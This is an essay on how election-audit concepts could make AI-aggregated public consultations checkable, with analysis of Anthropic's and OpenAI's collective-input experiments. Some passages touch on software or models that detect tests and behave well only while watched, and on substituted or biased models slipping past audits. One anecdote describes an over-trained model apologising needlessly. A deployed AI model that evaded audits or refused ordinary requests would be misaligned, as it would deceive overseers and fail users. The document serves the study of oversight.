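# Auditability requirements for AI systems that aggregate public input

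## How AI systems aggregate public input, and what election audits ask for

Public input is the opinions, votes or proposals that many people give to an organisation that asks for them. A ministry may ask what citizens think of a planned law, or a company may ask how its chatbot should behave. When thousands of people answer, somebody has to combine the answers into one result that a minister or an engineer can act on. Officials long did this by reading and counting. Now they and AI companies give part of the work to language models, the software behind chatbots, which can sort and summarise free text much faster than a team of readers.

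A result is auditable if outsiders, including those who distrust whoever produced it, can check whether it is right. An auditability requirement specifies what the body in charge must keep, publish or test to make that possible. Election scholars have worked on a version of this problem for years, because computers count nearly all American votes.

Here, a submission is one person's or organisation's recorded input. The aggregator is the whole procedure, human and machine, that turns submissions into one result. A synthesis is a text, written by a person or a model, that represents the content of many submissions. The outcome is the part of the result that has consequences, such as a winner, a list of principles or a reported majority.

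### From submissions to a result

The body running an aggregator typically collects submissions, removes spam and duplicates, moderates what remains, groups it into themes and summarises the themes. An AI developer may then train a model on the result.

The Collective Constitutional AI experiment covered every step from collecting public input to training a model on it, and its organisers recorded far more of their decisions than is usual. Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in AI. Anthropic trains its models on a "constitution", a list of principles, and its own staff had written the existing one. The experiment was an attempt to get a constitution from the American public instead. People did most of the work, while a formula sorted participants into groups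 and ranked their statements, and a language model was used only during training.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report that a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots without the screen had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, an open-source platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

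An auditor could question even these totals. The published average is 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would be about 38 each. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The vote total probably dates from before the team removed invalid participants, since 34 votes each would fit about 1,125 people.

That removal is the spam stage, and it was minor here. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Anthropic, 2023), the company's own account of the experiment, links to the code and to the data before and after the clean-up. In a consultation that anyone can answer, the spam filter may decide the outcome. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), a blog post by a Swansea councillor, cites a newspaper report on a University of Edinburgh study of a British consultation on vaping. According to that report, the health department identified 76% of 118,756 responses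 as fraudulent, almost all of them opposed to planned limits on disposable vapes, and 79.6% of the valid responses supported the plans. If those third-hand figures hold, roughly one in five of all responses supported the plans, and filtering turned a large majority against them into a large majority in favour. The filtering may well have been right, but an audit of the result would have to include it.

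The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using human moderators and criteria set in advance. The moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or badly phrased, along with requests that no constitution could meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." Moderation left 275 of the original 1,127 statements. Anthropic concedes that some of the decisions were subjective and that "reasonable people can disagree" with them.

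Grouping was the formula's part. Polis does not group statements by what they are about; it groups people by how they voted. A standard statistical method (principal components analysis) places each participant on a flat map, so that people who voted alike sit close together, and a clustering method then divides the map into groups. Two groups came out. The team scored every statement by its group-aware consensus, or GAC, which is the estimated chance that a random member of one group agrees with the statement, multiplied by the same chance for the other group:

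GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

With more groups, the score would have more factors. Multiplying them lets even a small group keep a statement's score low. If 99% of group A and 40% of group B agree, the score is about 0.40, however large group A is. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The ranking needed a cut-off, which the votes did not supply. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took statements from the top of the ranking until those also contained 95. Two people separated the ideas by hand and resolved their differences by discussion. The cut-off fell at a score of 0.723, so a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other (0.72) would have just missed. The length of a document that Anthropic's staff had written therefore determined how much of the public's list was kept. Huang and colleagues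 justify the choice as a way to keep the two constitutions comparable and lower the risk of a failed training run, and they acknowledge that there was no true reference point. Two of the statements they list as excluded for lack of consensus, one favouring the common good over individual rights and one favouring individual liberty over collective welfare, were among the 21 that the organisers had supplied.

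The next step, merging, took the place of summarising. Three people independently combined statements that made the same point, then agreed on a common version. For example, they merged "AI should not encourage racism" with two similar statements. Some participants may have repeated an idea only because Polis had never shown them the earlier version, and the team did not want to give such ideas extra weight by accident. But repetition can also mean that many people care about an idea. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and is not sure that the team made the right choice.

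Huang and colleagues published a table of the merges, which is more than most bodies do, but one entry lists the wrong sources. The entry for a principle about accepting all kinds of people cites two statements about asking the user for clarification. Those statements appear again in the next entry, where they belong, so this is surely a copying error, but it means readers can't use the table to trace the principle back to the participants' words.

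Staff then reworded each remaining statement as an instruction for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution has 75 principles.

A model first took part in the judging at this stage. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two possible answers to a prompt and decides which is more consistent with a given principle. Another model learns from these choices which answers to reward, and its rewards guide the chatbot's training. The team trained one chatbot on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. The public version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well at mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how faithfully it follows its 75 principles. Choices outside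 the constitution also shaped both chatbots a good deal. Early versions were so over-trained on harmlessness that they could answer "hey" with an apology for past misconduct. Staff corrected this by giving the harmlessness data less weight in training.

### What developers and governments do now

More recent projects give the model more of the work. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to contentious prompts, then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fully automated process in which one model studied the disagreements and proposed changes to the document, and a ranking model tested whether the changes brought it closer to the participants' views. A researcher also drafted proposals by hand, and OpenAI decided through internal review which changes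 to adopt. OpenAI warns that the automated results can change with the underlying model, and that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough. OpenAI was still investing in such feedback in March 2026, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

Anthropic has collected public input on the largest scale. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 according to The Next Web, Claude interviewed 80,508 users, and classifiers built on Claude sorted each person's main wish into a single category. The study was research, and no rule tied its findings to any decision. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that the constitution Anthropic announced for Claude in January 2026 is 84 pages long. Anthropic staff wrote at least some of it, since Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*,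 speaks as an employee who helped write it.

Governments use the same tools, often less formally. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026), a post from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, reports that civil servants increasingly use language models to read and analyse policy documents. One option it describes is for an analyst to paste a consultation response into a chat window. The post compares four ways of using AI, each tried on 63 United Nations texts. It finds no technical criterion for choosing among them; officials have to make that choice and answer for it.

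### The evidence-based election

Stark and Wagner (2012), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, argued that an election should produce convincing positive evidence that the reported outcome reflects how people voted. Before that, the usual safeguard was to certify the voting equipment. Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, explain that a voting machine runs on millions of lines of code containing many bugs, some of which let an attacker replace the vote-counting program, so nobody can be sure that the approved software is what ran on election day. They therefore ask for evidence that would hold even if the machine had misreported the votes, rather than proof that the machine worked correctly. This idea is close to what election scholars call software independence.

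An election audit needs a trustworthy record of each vote. Appel and Stark call for paper ballots, preferably marked by hand, because a handmade mark shows what the voter did. Machine-printed ballots are weaker evidence because voters rarely check them. In one experiment that Appel and Stark cite, researchers had a machine misprint one vote on every ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed. The record also has to stay complete, so officials carry out a compliance audit. They compare the number of ballots sent out with the number returned, check that the voters were eligible, and inspect seals and custody logs. Without this step an audit can do harm, because a careful recount of a corrupted set of ballots may replace a correct winner with a wrong one.

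Elections also use a rule published before the vote, such as that the candidate with the most votes wins. *A Framework for Trusted Elections*, a guide to checking election counts, treats it as difficult and perhaps impossible to show by testing that counting software is correct. It instead recommends several independent counts with separately written programs. This works only because the rule gives one right answer for a given set of ballots, so if two programs disagree, at least one is wrong.

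The last step is to check the outcome against the record. A risk-limiting audit does this with a known minimum chance of correcting the reported outcome if it is wrong. Officials examine randomly drawn paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

"Outcome" here means the winner, not the exact tally. If machines miscount some votes in every precinct but the count still gives the right winner, the audit will rightly let the result stand.

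Appel and Stark write about elections and do not discuss language models, so applying their standard to AI is an inference. The standard fits some stages of the 2023 experiment much better than others. The votes on Polis are a record of sorts, and the organisers published them in anonymous form. The consensus score is a published rule, so anyone with the data and the groups can recompute it and get the same ranking. Moderation and merging also had criteria, but a second team applying them to the same 1,127 statements would be very unlikely to end up with the same 275, and the difference would not show that either team had made a mistake.

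### Adding up from parts

Some rules have a further property that makes checking easy. A rule is summable if short totals from separate batches are enough to work out the result, so that nobody has to bring the individual records together. Plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins, is the plainest case. Take three precincts and three candidates:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
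| Precinct 1 | 120 | 90 | 40 |
| Precinct 2 | 70 | 110 | 60 |
| Precinct 3 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 290 | 280 | 180 |

Ana wins by ten votes. Each precinct can post its three numbers on the door at closing time, and any citizen can copy them down and add them up. This catches a false total at headquarters, but not a machine that reported false numbers in the first place. Appel and Stark make this point about paperless machines, whose printed results let people check the addition across precincts but not the program inside the machine.

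In instant-runoff voting, by contrast, first-choice totals may not be enough to determine the winner. Voters rank the candidates, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, and each of those ballots goes to the next candidate ranked on it. If the table shows first choices, Cleo drops out and 180 ballots move. If 100 of them rank Ben second and 80 rank Ana second, Ben wins by 380 to 370. If those two numbers are swapped, Ana wins by 390 to 360, even though the first-choice totals are the same.

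A precinct could instead report how many voters chose each possible ranking, which is manageable with three candidates. With ten, there are 3,628,800 complete rankings, far more than a precinct has voters, and the report is no longer short. In practice, someone has to gather the ballots' contents in one place or go back to every precinct after each elimination. Instant-runoff elections can still be audited, and Appel and Stark note that risk-limiting audits exist for them, but a citizen can no longer confirm the result from the totals posted on precinct doors.

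In the 2023 experiment, agreement with a statement can be calculated by adding up votes batch by batch once the groups are fixed. The groups themselves cannot be formed this way, because each participant's position on the map depends on how all the others voted.

A language model's synthesis is even further from an election count. Suppose a model summarises three batches of submissions and then summarises the three summaries. A concern raised by a handful of people in each batch may be left out of all three, though someone reading all the submissions together would have seen it often enough to report it. Running the model again doesn't check the result the way a recount does. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same submissions and instructions can produce a different text, and no published rule determines which text is correct. An election auditor can rely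 on a rule with a single right answer, and often on totals that add up. An auditor of a language model's synthesis has neither, which leaves open the question of what they can check.

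## The view that the result must be checkable without trusting the software

Software independence is a precise version of the demand for evidence that holds up regardless of what the software did. Ronald Rivest of MIT and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST introduced the term in a draft for the committee revising the national guidelines for voting machines. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) calls a voting system software independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot lead to an undetectable change or error in the outcome. If officials can also correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election, the system is strongly software independent.

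To test for software independence, Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, asks the reader to imagine an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software the voting system uses. If the adversary can then change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Paperless touchscreen machines fail this test because the only record of each vote is the one the program wrote. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner pass because people can recount the paper. Rivest (2025), in *Evidence-Based Elections and Software Independence*, a talk at the DEFCON hacker convention, said that even a candidate could supply the software, as long as officials audit. By the same reasoning, a public consultation that met the standard could use a model from any company, even one with a stake in the decision.

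### Why testing the software or publishing its code is not enough

*Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes* (Stark and Xie, 2019) argues that even thorough testing cannot establish whether machines that record a voter's choices on a touchscreen and print the ballot have changed who won. The paper counts the ways of using such a machine, which vary with the candidates chosen, the language, the font size, the time of day, the voter's speed and the number of changes of mind. A deliberately low count gives about 6 million combinations, and a more realistic one gives 1.2 × 10^47. Malicious software could alter votes in a small share of these combinations and still change the winner. It could also detect when it was being tested and work correctly until the test ended, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did. To catch changes to 5% of the votes reliably,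 testers would first have to record in minute detail how more than a million voters in each jurisdiction use the machines, but the median US jurisdiction has a turnout below 3,000.

Stark and Xie distinguish two claims that officials tend to confuse: that tests found no evidence of a problem, and that tests gave evidence that no problem changed the winner. Officials can truthfully make the first claim without testing anything. The gap between the two claims is surely wider for a language model, because its input is thousands of free-text submissions rather than a few dozen choices on a screen.

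Publishing the code helps people find bugs. *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (Conway, Blom and colleagues, 2016) reports that university researchers found three in the counting program that the Australian Capital Territory makes public. But neither publication nor certification shows which program actually ran. A formal proof that the program is correct has the same limit. *Software Independence Revisited* (Rivest and Virza, 2016) accepts that specialists can in principle prove that a program meets a written specification. The proof is relevant only if the machine runs that program and nothing that interferes with it, which Rivest and Virza believe nobody can establish in general.

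### Who can prove that something went wrong

Appel and Stark call software independence essential "but still too weak", because the definition requires that someone could detect an error but not that they could prove it to anyone else.

*Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) gives an example in which a hacked machine changes 5% of the votes in one contest as it prints the ballots. If 10% of voters check their printed ballot carefully, and half of those with an altered ballot notice the change, then 5% × 10% × 50% = 0.25% of voters, or one in 400, will ask for a new ballot. The machine still shifts the margin by almost ten percentage points. The voters who complain can't prove that they touched a different name on the screen, because nobody else saw them do it. Officials can't void the election on their word either, since a few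 dishonest voters could then void any election.

In the 2008 paper, Rivest counts such a machine as software independent, assuming that enough voters are alert, and holds that misbehaviour need not leave tangible proof. Appel and colleagues disagree with him about what counts as detection, and the example favours their view. They propose two further requirements. A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software error has made the outcome wrong, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence of that, whatever the software did. The second requirement protects officials against false claims that the outcome is wrong. Hand-marked paper ballots meet both requirements if officials guard and audit them.

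If the ministry publishes the submissions to a consultation, a resident who wrote about flooding can point to theirs when the synthesis doesn't mention it. A voter at a touchscreen can't do this, because the ballot is secret. But the omission isn't evidence that the synthesis is wrong, since a fair summary may leave out a point that one person made. The ministry has a similar problem if someone accuses it of burying objections. Even if it publishes every submission, it may still lack a convincing defence, because no published rule determined which objections had to appear.

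### The formal version

The US federal guidelines have included software independence since February 2021, but the original definition leaves several of its terms open to interpretation. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan, Stark and colleagues, 2023) restates that definition mathematically.

P[S] denotes an election system P running correct software S. "Correct" means that S properly applies the chosen voting rule to the votes of eligible voters. S stands for the parts that nobody should have to rely on, and P includes everything else, such as poll workers, paper and locks. P[S′] is the same system with altered software. For a given set of votes v, a system has one or more possible runs. Each run E produces a result and leaves evidence. An audit a takes that evidence and returns T (pass) or F (fail), and A is the set of all available audits.

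In the basic definition, a system is software independent if A contains an audit that works for all possible votes and against every altered version. "Works" means that either every run of the altered version gives a result that the correct software could have given, or at least one run fails the audit. This is weak. Software that can cheat in a thousand ways satisfies it if the audit would catch only one of them. Jamroga and colleagues therefore give a stronger form, which must hold for every single run E′ of every altered version:

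result(E′) is a result that P[S] could give for v, or a(E′) = F

Jamroga and colleagues point out that the original wording of this condition, read literally, allows an audit that rejects every election without examining anything, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. They add a soundness condition that every run of the correct system must pass the audit, so a(E) = T whenever E is a run of P[S].

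Whether an error is detectable then depends on what is in A. An audit belongs there only if the law permits it and officials have the time and money to do it. A system may be software independent only if investigators can examine the hard disks. The answer can change as methods improve, just as DNA tests changed what counted as evidence of a crime. An audit also can't use evidence that nobody kept. Similarly, a consultation's result might be checkable in a country that lets outsiders read the submissions but not in one whose privacy law forbids it.

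Auditors may use software of their own. Jamroga and colleagues argue that this software can be trusted if its inputs and purpose are public, because anyone who doubts it can then rewrite it from scratch. This argument is easy to accept for a program that adds up votes.

The definition also assumes that everything outside S behaves properly. Jamroga and colleagues give the example of a system in which one official counts the paper ballots in private, compares the total with the computer's, and raises the alarm if they differ. The system is software independent, yet a dishonest official could announce any winner without outsiders being able to tell. A check on the software alone would likewise leave out the human moderation in the 2023 Anthropic experiment. Jamroga and colleagues note that the same method can cover people and procedures if S includes them.

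Most audits examine a random sample, so a yes-or-no definition is too crude. Suppose auditors draw one paper ballot and compare it with its scanned image. If software altered 5% of the images, they have a 5% chance of noticing. The error is detectable in principle but will nearly always get through. Jamroga and colleagues therefore measure an audit by ε, the largest chance that it rejects a correct outcome, and δ, the largest chance that it accepts a wrong one. They assume that the attacker knows the audit plan but not which ballots the auditors will draw, and that the auditors don't know the attack.

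| Audit | ε (rejects a right outcome) | δ (accepts a wrong outcome) |
|---|---|---|
| Full hand count of trustworthy paper | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-limiting audit with a 5% risk limit | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ignoring the evidence and rejecting at random 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 1 |

An election is strictly software independent if both numbers are zero. It is loosely software independent if they add up to less than 1, which means only that the audit does better than guessing.

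### Rules that involve chance

Some voting rules leave part of the result to chance, if only to break ties. Rivest accepted this in a 2008 paper, as long as every outcome the software may reach is legally acceptable given the votes. Jamroga and colleagues formalize the idea by calling an outcome admissible if the correct system has a nonzero probability of producing it from the given votes. An outcome with zero probability is presumed wrong. When an outcome is admissible, a single election cannot show whether the software gave it the right probability, because checking that would require running the count again.

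A 2012 council election in Griffith, New South Wales, shows that certification can miss errors in counting software. Voters there rank the candidates, and when a winning candidate has more votes than needed, the computer passes the surplus on to other candidates by drawing ballots at random. Conway and colleagues rewrote the counting program from the published specification and ran it a million times for each contest in the state's council elections that year. As they read the rules, the computer should have drawn from the 99 votes a candidate had just received in one step of the Griffith count, but it drew from 182, including 83 that had arrived earlier. Rina Mercuri lost that election, and they believe the error had cut her chance of a seat from about 91% to about 10%. The Electoral Commission corrected its program when Conway and colleagues reported the fault, although they caution that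 the law is vague and their own count may contain mistakes. The fault had been missed by both the expert who certified that the specification followed the law and the testing company that certified that the program followed the specification.

Under the correct rule, Mercuri would still have lost about nine times in a hundred. Her loss was therefore an admissible outcome and doesn't violate the definition of software independence. Jamroga and colleagues also define a stricter property, software resilience, under which altered software must not remove any outcome that the correct software could reach. This property doesn't rule out the fault either, because the faulty program still gave Mercuri a one-in-ten chance of winning.

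The official record of the count exposed the error because it showed 182 votes being moved where the rule allowed 99. An auditor could check that number without knowing anything about probabilities. Bad luck alone leaves no such trace, as in another contest, in Mosman, where Anne Connon had a 96.8% chance of winning but lost because of the rule itself, without any software error. Jamroga and colleagues suggest taking the random choice out of the software, for example by tossing a coin in public, and Conway and colleagues propose a public seed, the number that fixes a computer's random choices.

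### Why a language model passes without any check

None of these election papers discusses language models, so applying the definition to a language model requires a small inference. The result is odd.

A language model writes a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then draws one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

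P(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × … × p(last token, given all the others)

Users can adjust how adventurous the draws are through a setting called temperature. As Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, point out, this rescales the probabilities without removing any token. Every factor in the product is therefore above zero, including the probability of stopping at the end, and so is the product. (A computer may round the very smallest probabilities down to zero, but that has nothing to do with whether a text is faithful to the submissions.)

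Suppose a thousand people write to a council to oppose a bypass, and the synthesis reports that they welcome it. If the text contains 100 tokens and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being generated, the probability of the whole text is 10^-600. Any probability above zero is enough to make a text admissible, so this text and every other text up to the length limit are admissible for any set of submissions.

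In its stronger form, the condition requires each run of an altered system either to give a result that the correct system could have given or to fail the audit. When every text is admissible, every run meets the first requirement. The condition would still hold if someone hacked the model, swapped it for another, or replaced it with a file written in advance by the council leader's office. An audit that accepts everything then has ε = 0, because it never rejects an admissible text, and δ = 0, because there are no inadmissible texts for it to accept, so by this measure it is as good as a full hand count.

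Soundness makes the problem worse because it requires that correct runs pass. The correct system might have produced any text at all, so under that rule an auditor who sees only the submissions and the finished text could never fail a text.

Many systems cut off unlikely tokens, which shrinks the set of admissible texts but doesn't reliably exclude false summaries. In top-k sampling the model draws only from the k most probable tokens, and in top-p sampling only from the most probable ones that together reach a share p of the total. Garcés Arias and colleagues took stories, news reports and encyclopaedia articles by human writers and checked which of the writers' tokens five open models could have produced. With k = 50 or p = 0.9, the models could not have produced about 8% of them. The models were fairly small and the texts weren't summaries, so the figure for a consultation would differ.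 Still, a careful analyst's summary could easily contain one excluded token and become inadmissible, while a false summary in common words, such as "Most residents support the plan", remained admissible.

Another idea is to raise the threshold above zero and accept only outcomes with a probability of at least, say, 5%. In the New South Wales elections, this would have accepted Mercuri's loss (9% under the correct rule) and rejected Connon's (3.2%), the reverse of what it should have done. The test fails completely for texts. If the tokens of a 300-token summary have a typical probability of 0.7 each, the whole summary has a probability of about 10^-46, and so does any equally good alternative.

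### Three repairs and their costs

If the model's operator publishes the seed along with the settings, the random draws are fixed, and in principle only one text is valid. In practice, small numerical differences between computers still change some tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tolerates these differences. A verifier feeds the published text into a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and measures, token by token, how far the text departs from what the copy would have drawn. Over 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three alternatives. In the paper's tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost every time that a provider had substituted a compressed, cheaper version of the model.

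The verifier needs the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders would have to rely on a verifier to whom the company grants access. Jamroga and colleagues' reason for trusting audit software, that people can write it again from scratch, does not apply to a language model's weights. A cryptographic proof could in theory replace the trusted verifier, and Rivest and Virza describe systems that attach to each output a proof that anyone can check. In late 2025, producing such proofs for language models was still too slow to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of modest size would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a text of 2,000 tokens.

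Even if such a proof cost nothing, it would show only that a particular model with particular instructions wrote the text, which is less than the council's residents want to know. The text would pass even if the model leaned towards the council's view or had been instructed to stress the positive. Rivest's maxim was "Verify the election results, not the voting system", but this proof verifies the system. Unless the choice of seed is public, whoever picks it could also try hundreds and keep the most convenient text.

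An election audit checks the winner, not the exact tally. A consultation could likewise define its outcome more coarsely, as a single claim in the synthesis, such as that most respondents oppose the bypass, and leave the wording aside. This helps only if something other than the model determines which claim is right, for example a count by people who read each submission and mark it for or against. Otherwise, both outcomes remain admissible, because a model that can write any text can also write the opposite claim.

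Election methods then apply almost unchanged, with the model in the role of the ballot scanner. For audits that compare single ballots with the machine's reading of them, Appel and colleagues estimate that, at a 5% risk limit, the number of ballots to check is about 7 divided by the margin. If the model had labelled every submission and reported a margin of ten percentage points, auditors would have to read about 70 submissions, provided the labels were accurate and people agreed on how to read the submissions. The audit would check only the coarse outcome, not the reasons residents gave or the conditions under which they might accept the road, which are often why a council asked for free text.

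Conway and colleagues had to repeat the count many times to measure the damage in Griffith, and an auditor could run an aggregator many times too. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats a related problem as a statistical test. An auditor collects samples from a company's model and from a trusted reference copy, then tests whether both come from the same distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible texts of 500 tokens, but the test can still work because a model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each position.

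The number of runs the auditor needs depends on the size of the fault. A handful would reveal a change like the one in Griffith, from 91% to 10%. If a model used to mention flooding in 50% of its summaries and an altered version mentions it in 45%, ordinary sample-size formulas call for roughly 1,600 runs of each version. The auditor again needs a trusted copy, and a system that recognises a test can behave well during it. Even unlimited runs would test only the model's general behaviour, not the one text the council published. The council could run an unaltered model a thousand times and publish the one summary in which residents welcome the bypass. Reruns would show that such a summary is rare, which is good reason for suspicion but, by the definition, not proof of error.

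### Whether the definition needs a rule that people could apply by hand

A critic can object that these repairs leave the underlying problem unsolved. Jamroga and colleagues define correct software as software that properly computes the chosen voting rule, and the rest of the definition depends on this. For most elections, people could apply that rule by hand. For a synthesis, there may be no such rule. If the only description of a correct text is "what this model writes from these submissions", auditors can only judge the model against its own output, and it can't fail. On this objection, software independence has no meaning for language-model aggregation, so the aggregation can't violate it, and an official who claims the property for a consultation is making an empty claim.

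The objection succeeds against any attempt to define correctness through the model's own output, with or without a seed. The best reply is to define correctness instead by a rule that people can use to test a finished text against the submissions. A council might announce in advance that every figure in the synthesis must lie within five percentage points of a hand count, and that any concern raised by at least a tenth of respondents must appear. Many different texts would pass, and all of them would be admissible, whoever or whatever wrote them. The claim that residents welcome the bypass would fail. Altered software would then either write a text that passes or be caught by people who read the submissions, which is what Rivest and Wack asked for.

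Such a test needs human judgement, but so do elections. Appel and Stark report that in Minnesota's 2008 Senate election the state board could not interpret about one in 10,000 of the 2.4 million votes, but nobody concluded from this that the election had no correct result.

The reply depends on how well readers agree, and one in 10,000 is a hard figure to match when they are judging prose. Suppose a panel wrongly fails a fifth of the good texts and wrongly passes a fifth of the bad ones. Even if no attacker could raise those rates, ε and δ would add up to 0.4. The system would be loosely software independent, but 0.4 is far above the 0.05 of an ordinary risk-limiting audit. An attacker probably could raise the rates by writing the kind of text on which readers disagree.

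## The view that auditors should test whether the result represents people

When people check a finished text by hand, the audit is only as reliable as their agreement with each other. A rule that a computer can apply would avoid this problem, and social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has several. Supporters of this view would test whether a result has a property that anyone can calculate from the submissions, rather than try to reproduce the result or find out how the software arrived at it. The same test applies to a list written by a moderator, a minister or a hacked language model, so the auditor does not need the model's weights or seed.

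In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) built such a test for deliberative polls, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy in small groups and then put questions to a panel of experts. The experts have time for perhaps ten of the dozens or hundreds of questions proposed, and De and colleagues audit the selection. They do not discuss government consultations or AI constitutions, so applying their test to those is an inference.

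### Justified representation

If n people have made proposals and the final list has room for k items, then proportionally every n/k people deserve one item. Justified representation requires that every group of at least n/k people with a shared concern gets something on the list that serves it. Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced it for elections in which voters approve or reject each candidate. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applies it to the comments that an online platform shows first.

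De and colleagues extend it to ratings. Let u(q) be a person's rating of proposal q, and v the same person's rating of whichever listed item they like best. The list fails if there is a submitted proposal q and a group of at least n/k people for whom

lowest u(q) in the group > highest v in the group

If c is the size of the largest group that meets this condition for any proposal, the list's score is c × k / n. Lower is better, and a score of 1 or more is a failure.

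Take a council that asks 12 residents about a planned bypass and has room for three concerns on its list. Any four residents with a shared concern deserve an item. One resident proposed flooding, but the council left it out. Six residents are content with the list and care little about flooding. The other six give these ratings out of ten:

| Resident | Flooding | Best item on the list |
|---|---|---|
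| A | 9 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 5 |
| F | 9 | 8 |

Residents A to E all rate flooding at 6 or more, and none of them rates a listed item above 5. The score is 5 × 3 / 12 = 1.25, so the list fails. If the list had included an item that D and E rated 8, only A, B and C would be left in the group. The score would then be 3 × 3 / 12 = 0.75, and the list would pass.

F also prefers flooding to everything on the list but doesn't count towards the five, because the group has to share one threshold and F's 8 for a listed item is higher than E's 6 for flooding. The shared threshold makes the test more lenient than a count of everyone who would rather have had something else. The test is lenient because *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows, for a closely related requirement, that without a shared threshold there may be no list that passes.

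The simpler of two algorithms finds the score by trying every person's v as the threshold for each proposal. At each threshold, it counts the people who rate the proposal above the threshold and everything on the list at or below it. For flooding, the count is one at a threshold of 2, two at 3, three at 4, five at 5, and two (A and F) at F's 8. With m proposals, this takes about m × n² steps.

The faster algorithm sorts the people first, then lowers the threshold once from top to bottom. People join the count when the threshold falls below their rating of the proposal, and leave for good when it falls below their rating of a listed item. Nobody joins or leaves twice, so sorting accounts for most of the about m × n × log n steps. With 100,000 people and as many proposals, that is roughly 10^11 steps instead of 10^15, which makes the audit practical.

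Either program is short enough for a sceptic to rewrite from scratch, which is Jamroga and colleagues' condition for trusting an auditor's software. The ratings are harder to obtain. Nobody had asked the participants to rate one another's questions, so De and colleagues estimated the ratings from the text. They used an embedding model, which turns each question into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. The cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when they nearly match. De and colleagues used the similarity between a participant's own question and another question as that participant's rating of the other question. They preferred this to a more elaborate prediction because they could explain it to moderators and participants.

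### What the audit found in 12 panels

De and colleagues applied the test to 12 past panels from three deliberations run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Eight panels came from a 2023 event on reforming American democracy, and four from two forums that Meta held on AI chatbots and AI agents. Each panel received between 48 and 293 questions and had room for 7 to 11.

They compared the questions that moderators had asked with several alternative lists. Two were extractive, selecting from the participants' own questions. One drew questions at random, and the other used an integer program, an optimisation method, to look for the selection with the lowest possible score. The rest were abstractive, made up of new questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote to summarise all the participants' questions. It did this 100 times for each panel, with the participants' questions in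 a different order each time.

| Source of the list | Lowest score | Highest score | Panels scoring 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (average of 100) | 1.08 | 1.46 | 12 |
| Moderators | 0.74 | 2.23 | 6 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100) | 0.55 | 1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100) | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Integer program | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0 |

Half of the moderators' lists failed, but three of those six failed by one person. In one panel with 54 questions and eight places, a group needed seven members to deserve a place, and the largest unserved group had exactly seven. The two worst scores, 1.68 and 2.23, come from panels in which moderators had bundled near-identical questions. For the audit, De and colleagues took one question from each bundle at a time and averaged the scores, which may make these lists look worse than they were. The clearest failure is a panel on AI agents, where about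 26 of 164 questions raised the same unserved concern, against a threshold of 20.5.

Moderators also had other aims. The integer program's list for the first panel scored 0.42, half the moderators' 0.84, but one of its eight questions was how to "change the system to benefit all Americans in their voting right". A moderator could reasonably drop that question as too vague for an expert to answer. The moderators' list included a question about how soon any reform would take effect.

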